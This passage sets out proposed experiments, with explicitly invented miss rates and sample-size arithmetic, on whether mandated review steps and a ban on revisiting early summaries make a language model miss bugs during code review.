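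Good evidence shows that a second complete examination finds missed injuries, but only weak evidence suggests that patients benefit. None of these studies tested whether the fixed order of the first examination caused the misses. Trauma care does show that a team can keep a strict order where delay is dangerous and rely on a later examination to find what the first one missed.

### An experiment on missed findings

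Testing the missed-finding claim requires the added-nodule design from radiology. A model would review two versions of many code files, all containing a known bug, such as the open connection. Only one version of each file would also contain a more obvious bug, such as the date bug. The model would review both versions with the mandated steps and with free-form reasoning, and researchers would score only whether it found the less obvious bug.

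Suppose the model missed the open connection at these invented rates:

| | No date bug | Date bug present | Cost of the first finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Mandated steps | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

The average miss rate is 25% with or without the steps, so a study that compared only the averages would find no harm. But a first finding raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points with the steps, compared with 10 without them. The steps reduce misses when the open connection is the only bug and increase them when the file also contains the date bug.

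The number of cases needed in each of the four cells is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the two increases in miss rate, 0.10, and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four miss rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. For these rates, S is 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.1275 + 0.2275 = 0.725, so n is about 570. Detecting a simple difference between miss rates of 20% and 30% would take only about 290 cases per cell.

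The 570 cases must be independent, so reviewing ten files 57 times each would not be enough. Using the same files in all four cells would probably reduce the number needed, because each file would serve as its own comparison. Running each file several times would also reduce the effect of chance differences between runs.

Both procedures must tell the model to report every fault and give it room to list more than one. Researchers should include the runs in which the model missed the date bug, since leaving them out can create a false effect. They should also count false reports as well as correct ones. A third procedure that lets the model do the same checks in any order would show whether any harm came from the order or from the checks.

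### An experiment on early errors

Testing whether early errors propagate requires starting every review with the same early error. Planted errors may be easier for the model to notice than its own, so researchers should collect runs in which the model itself described the missing last day of the month as intended. They would copy each run at that point, then let the model reopen and correct the summary in one copy and require it to treat the summary as finished in the other. Both copies would still include the code.

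The researchers would then count how often the final report missed the date bug. A higher miss rate when return is forbidden would mean that the rule lowers the recovery rate. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40% would take about 350 independent cases in each group, while a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 90. Another group could receive only the summary, as in some pipelines, to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of losing access to the code.

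The test should also include correct summaries, because a model that can revise its earlier work may introduce errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and letting the model return to them corrects 20 of the 100 reviews based on them. If it also introduces errors into 5% of the 900 reviews that began with a correct summary, it causes 45 new errors, for a net increase of 25. Allowing changes only when the model can quote a conflicting line of code might keep most of the corrections and prevent many of the new errors.

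A reasoning model may privately disregard a bad summary even when the procedure forbids changing it. The researchers should count this as recovery if the model names the date bug in its final report. They should also record how often each procedure produces a bad summary.
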